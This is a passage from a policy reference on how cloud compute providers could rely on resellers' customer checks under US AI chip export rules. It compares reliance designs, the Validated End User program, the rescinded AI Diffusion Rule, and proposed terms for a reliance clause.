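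B most resembles the Nairobi bank that holds a dollar account in New York, because it continuously buys capacity from A and uses it to serve customers who have no contract with A. If C's engineers log in to A's machines directly, the arrangement is closest to a payable-through account, where the correspondent bank must be satisfied that the respondent bank has checked the customers who use the account directly.

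If A treated B only as a respondent, A would vet B, watch for strange activity and ask questions when it saw some. That isn't enough under the US export rule of November 2026, because A may need to know where C and its ultimate parent are headquartered before anything looks strange.

A cloud reseller has far fewer large compute customers than a respondent bank has customers. The export threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a reseller with 100,000 H100s can have at most 131 customers at a time who each exceed it. A provider could reasonably receive an ownership chart for each of them.

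It therefore makes sense for A to treat B as a respondent for small customers and, for large ones, to require the information that reliance would give it. However, the export threshold may apply to all Chinese and other covered customers combined, in which case small customers count too. A could then have each reseller report the total computing power it supplies to covered customers, without naming those below the threshold.

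### Four designs compared

A government that wanted A to use B's work could choose among at least four arrangements.

| Design | Who checks C | Who is liable | Who judges B | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance with retained liability | B, under its own country's law | A, for the failed check | A, within limits set by A's government | A's regulator penalizes A, and A checks C itself |
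| Home-country rules for resellers | B, under rules from A's country | A, for failing to enforce the rules | A, against its home standard | A ends its contract with B |
| Correspondent vetting | B, under its own country's law | A, for poor vetting or monitoring of B | A | A questions B, then refuses C's work or drops B |
| Government approval | B, under conditions in the approval | B, for breaking the conditions | The approving government | The government withdraws approval |

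To see the differences, suppose a Shenzhen company secretly owns C, and B missed this because its staff accepted an ownership chart without checking it against the company register.

Under reliance with retained liability, A's regulator treats B's careless check as A's own. A pays the penalty, tries to recover the money from B, and has reason to doubt every other file it took from B. This gives A the strongest motive to test B's files beforehand, at least if the penalty is large enough.

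With home-country rules, the dispute is about B's program. If A had to drop B, as under the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, C and B's honest customers would all lose access to A's chips. But this design works even where B has no supervisor, which probably explains its appeal to the United States.

As the correspondent, A has no duty to know who owns C from the start. If C's engineers log in from Shenzhen every morning, A should notice and ask B to explain. If B's answer is poor, A can refuse C's work, but by then C may have been training its model for several weeks.

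Under government approval, A looks B up on an official list and needs to do little else. The government is responsible for finding out whether B's checks are careless. It can demand evidence that B would never show a competitor, but it needs enough inspectors to do this for every approved provider.

Governments can also have a financial interest in trusting a foreign firm. The American licensing policy of January 2026 depends on customer checks by the Chinese buyer. According to Baker McKenzie, the policy was part of a plan to let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. An official who rejected a buyer's customer checks would also give up the government's share of the sale, much as a bank loses business when it rejects an introducer.

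### The Validated End User program

The United States created a version of the fourth design in October 2024 by expanding its validated end user (VEU) program. A VEU is a foreign company the government has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship certain goods to it without getting a license each time. The original program covered companies in India and China. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) extended it to data centers in other countries where AI chips required a license, except countries under a US arms embargo.

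To apply, a data center had to provide, among other things:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented this or there were similarly exceptional circumstances
- an overview of its dealings with any organization on several US blacklists
- its plans for physical security and cybersecurity
- a description of how much computing power its various end uses required
- if it was a cloud provider, its process for managing its customers' identities and access

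The company also had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials, and its government had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. A well-run company could therefore have failed to get approval because its government wouldn't negotiate.

A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with other agencies where appropriate, decided on each application. The committee's rules as of summer 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, required a unanimous vote to approve a company, so any one department could keep a data center out. Removing a company required only a majority vote.

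Approval covered specific data centers, according to BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, and came with conditions tailored to the risk. The government could, for example, forbid a data center from supplying computing power above a set threshold to companies or countries of concern. Twice a year, the data center had to report on the chips it had received, who its customers were, and how they were using its computing power.

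This fills several gaps in the A-B-C example. An authority sees the customer list, can visit the site and learns something about how customers use the computing. Recommendation 17 leaves monitoring of use to the relying firm. The government also publishes the names of approved companies in its export regulations, so A could check whether B is approved.

Approval under the program only lets an exporter deliver chips. It isn't reliance, because it doesn't let another cloud provider treat the data center's customer checks as its own. The customer list goes to the US government, so A would still have to ask B who C was.

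#### Universal and national versions

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The rule split the data center program in two, based on where a company was headquartered.

Universal VEU status was for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one authorization would let such a company build data centers around the world, except in arms-embargoed countries. An analysis on JD Supra said National VEU status was for companies based elsewhere, apart from Macau and the embargoed countries, and covered only specified locations. An American company could have used the same authorization in Kuala Lumpur and Nairobi, while a Malaysian company would have needed approval for the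 specific locations where it wanted to build.

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required both kinds of company to have a credible plan for meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards at large data centers, or a proven record of meeting them. The split therefore resembled the EU's mixture of country lists and judgments about individual firms, except that a single government made all the judgments.

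#### After the rescission

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. But the text remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the rule in November 2026 and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule.

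The division into universal and national status came from the rescinded rule and appears to have gone with it. It is unclear whether the original data center program survived. That program dates from October 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding the later rule wouldn't necessarily end it. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept an exception for chip manufacturing. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, a newsletter for investors, says in one place that the bureau removed the whole data center framework and in others that it removed only the framework's caps.

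Advance approval would still be useful to data centers. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, a Malaysian-owned data center can't receive advanced chips without a license, so advance approval could save its suppliers from applying for each shipment.

A provider that depends on one government's approval is exposed to changes in that government's policy. A foreign provider that started preparing for national validated end-user (VEU) status in January 2025 learned four months later that the US government planned to abolish it. Banks also face changes to country lists, but a bank that loses the right to rely on a foreign firm's customer checks can usually repeat them itself. A data center that loses its approval has no similar fallback, because it can't make its own chips.

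### Proposals for shared customer checks

Neither Egan and Heim's proposal nor the later one by Heim and colleagues sets out conditions for one provider to use another's customer check in place of its own.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to stop anyone from training an AI model with more than a chosen amount of computing power. It combines limits built into hardware, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls on making and selling chips.

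Customer checks in this system help trace computing power to the organizations that can use it, alongside a global registry and records of who has held each chip. They also prevent violations, because a seller can refuse a buyer who fails the check. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to an employer withholding income tax before paying wages. Auditors would later examine supply chains and usage logs, much as tax inspectors examine old returns.

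This division of work would help a provider that wanted to rely on another, because somebody other than the two companies would be looking for false files. But in their outline of the system, Al Ramiah and colleagues do not say whether a provider could accept a foreign provider's check, what it would have to receive, or who would answer for a mistake. They drew their mechanisms mainly from research on verifying and enforcing international AI agreements.

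Agreeing on whom to check would also be difficult. Al Ramiah and colleagues give two examples of thresholds that appear in regulatory proposals: a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or a training run of 10^25 operations in total. The X-ray company's 4,000 chips can perform at most 4 × 10^18 operations per second, only 4 percent of the first threshold, but at full speed they would pass the second in about 29 days.

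If B's country used the first threshold and A's used the second, A would have to identify the X-ray company but B would not. A might then have no file to rely on, even if the two countries had equally good supervisors. A reliance agreement therefore needs matching thresholds, or a lower one in the country of the provider that makes the check. Banks seldom face this problem when they rely on a check made at account opening, because they check customers of every size.

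The Remote Access Security Act could give the United States a chance to write a reliance rule. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill, if enacted, would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue regulations specifying which technology needs a license for remote use and how the bureau would review applications. The same regulations could set out when an American provider may use a foreign reseller's customer file. They could also repeat the 2024 approach and require the reseller to follow American rules.

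### Objections to reliance between providers

One reasonable worry is that providers might move to countries that don't require customer checks. Several VPN companies left India rather than identify their customers, and Gayed, a commentator who favors deregulation, argues that the AI Diffusion Rule pushed allied governments toward suppliers of non-American hardware.

A reliance rule could work in the other direction. If A had to identify C anyway, it would prefer a reseller whose checks it could use, because with any other reseller it would have to repeat the checks. B would then have a commercial reason to stay in a country with a good supervisor, or to ask its government for one. This works only if most suppliers of scarce chips have the same duty as A, because resellers could switch to any large supplier that didn't.

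The United States can put some pressure on such a provider because its export rules cover American chips wherever they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it may place foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them. That threat is much weaker against a provider whose chips don't depend on American technology.

Confidentiality is a more immediate problem, because A and B may be competitors. B would tell A the names of its most valuable customers and what they plan to do. A's contract could restrict this information to compliance staff and forbid the sales department from using it, but B would have trouble proving a breach if A's salespeople called C a month later.

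B could send the file to a government or an independent custodian instead. A data center that applied for VEU status had to show its customer list to American officials rather than to other cloud companies. But if A never learns C's name, it can't search for C on the Entity List or investigate warning signs. If a custodian told A only that C had passed, A would be in the same position as a bank that received a letter of assurance without the facts behind it. For the largest customers, A probably has to know the name, and B has to decide whether access to A's chips is worth disclosing it.

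Data protection law can also stop B from sending its records abroad. Cloud records can contain more personal information than a company's ownership chart, including individual engineers' login times and network addresses. The American VEU rule excused applicants from supplying a customer list if the law prohibited them from disclosing it.

A doesn't need most of this information at the start. To apply the American headquarters test, it needs the names and locations of C, its parent and the companies in between. European data protection law mainly protects people, so B could often send these facts with little difficulty. B could keep passports and login records at home unless A had a specific reason to request them. Sanctions checks would still require the names of individual owners, and this approach doesn't help where a country also restricts exports of business records.

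The system might also be too expensive for all but large companies. A small reseller may have no compliance department, and its government may not want to negotiate on its behalf. The November 2026 rule already favors American-owned data centers over their local competitors in five countries.

The cost of customer checks alone shouldn't exclude many small resellers. If C used A's 1,000 chips for 2,000 hours at $2 per chip-hour, that would bring in $4 million. If A spent $20,000 a year inspecting B's files, that would be 0.5 percent of the revenue from C. A reseller whose customers all fell below the threshold wouldn't need the arrangement, though A would still vet the reseller itself.

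The security standards for VEU status are harder for a small company to meet, because it can't spread the cost of round-the-clock monitoring and trained staff over many data centers. Governments that want small providers to qualify should separate the conditions for relying on a provider's customer checks from the standards for data center security, since a reseller that owns no chips can still check its customers very well.

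Finally, a government may refuse to trust a rival's supervisor. The United States, for example, would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese supervisor's assessment of a Chinese cloud company. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said that sending advanced models or chips abroad carried some risk even if the recipient was a validated company in an allied country with robust export controls.

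Recognition could begin between two allies rather than among all countries. They could start with each other's largest providers, have their inspectors review customer files together, and stop if the results were poor. Recognition can also be one-way. If one country supervises its providers well and the other doesn't, only the second country's providers should be able to rely on checks done by the first's.

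This objection seems decisive between rival countries as long as reliance depends on the local supervisor. An American provider that is legally allowed to serve a Chinese reseller's customers would have to check the large ones itself or turn them away. It might get permission to inspect the reseller's files, but the Chinese government could withdraw that permission at any time and might not let the files leave the country. International agreements between rivals would need evidence that doesn't come from either side's cloud companies.

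### Minimum terms for a reliance clause

The following terms are original to this reference. They cover customers whose computing power is above a threshold that A's government would set. For customers below the threshold, A would treat B as a respondent.

1. A may use B's findings on a customer's legal identity, headquarters and stated purpose, and on its ownership up to the ultimate parent and the people behind it. A must still monitor its own chips.
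2. The law in B's country requires B to make these checks at the same threshold or a lower one, and a public authority inspects B's customer files. If there is no such authority, A's government may approve B after inspecting it.
3. B must have made the check itself or used an agent that followed B's procedures. A may not rely on a check that B took from another provider.
4. A must hold the findings before the customer's work reaches A's chips.
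5. B must send copies of the evidence within five working days of a request, and keep them for five years after the customer last uses A's chips. Before relying on B, A must confirm that the law allows these transfers and test several complete files.
6. B must tell A within two working days if the customer's owners, headquarters or stated purpose change.
7. B must report each month how many of A's chips each large customer used. It must also report the total computing power it supplied from A's chips to customers from restricted countries, including small customers.
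8. A may use the information only for compliance and may not give it to its sales staff.
9. A is liable for a failed check as if its own staff had made it, but may recover its losses from B under their contract.
10. If B can't produce a file, or a finding proves false, A must suspend that customer's access until A has checked the customer itself. If A finds repeated failures, it must stop relying on B and recheck all of B's large customers within 30 days.

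The sixth term goes beyond Recommendation 17 because a twelve-week rental could end before B's next annual review. The tenth term is less disruptive to B's other customers than the 2024 proposal, because A can keep serving those who pass a new check.

A and B could put most of these terms into a contract today. The second and ninth terms need a law, because a contract can't give B a public supervisor or make a regulator accept B's check as A's. Without a law on both points, A could still collect B's file on the X-ray company as evidence, but it would have to make the check itself.
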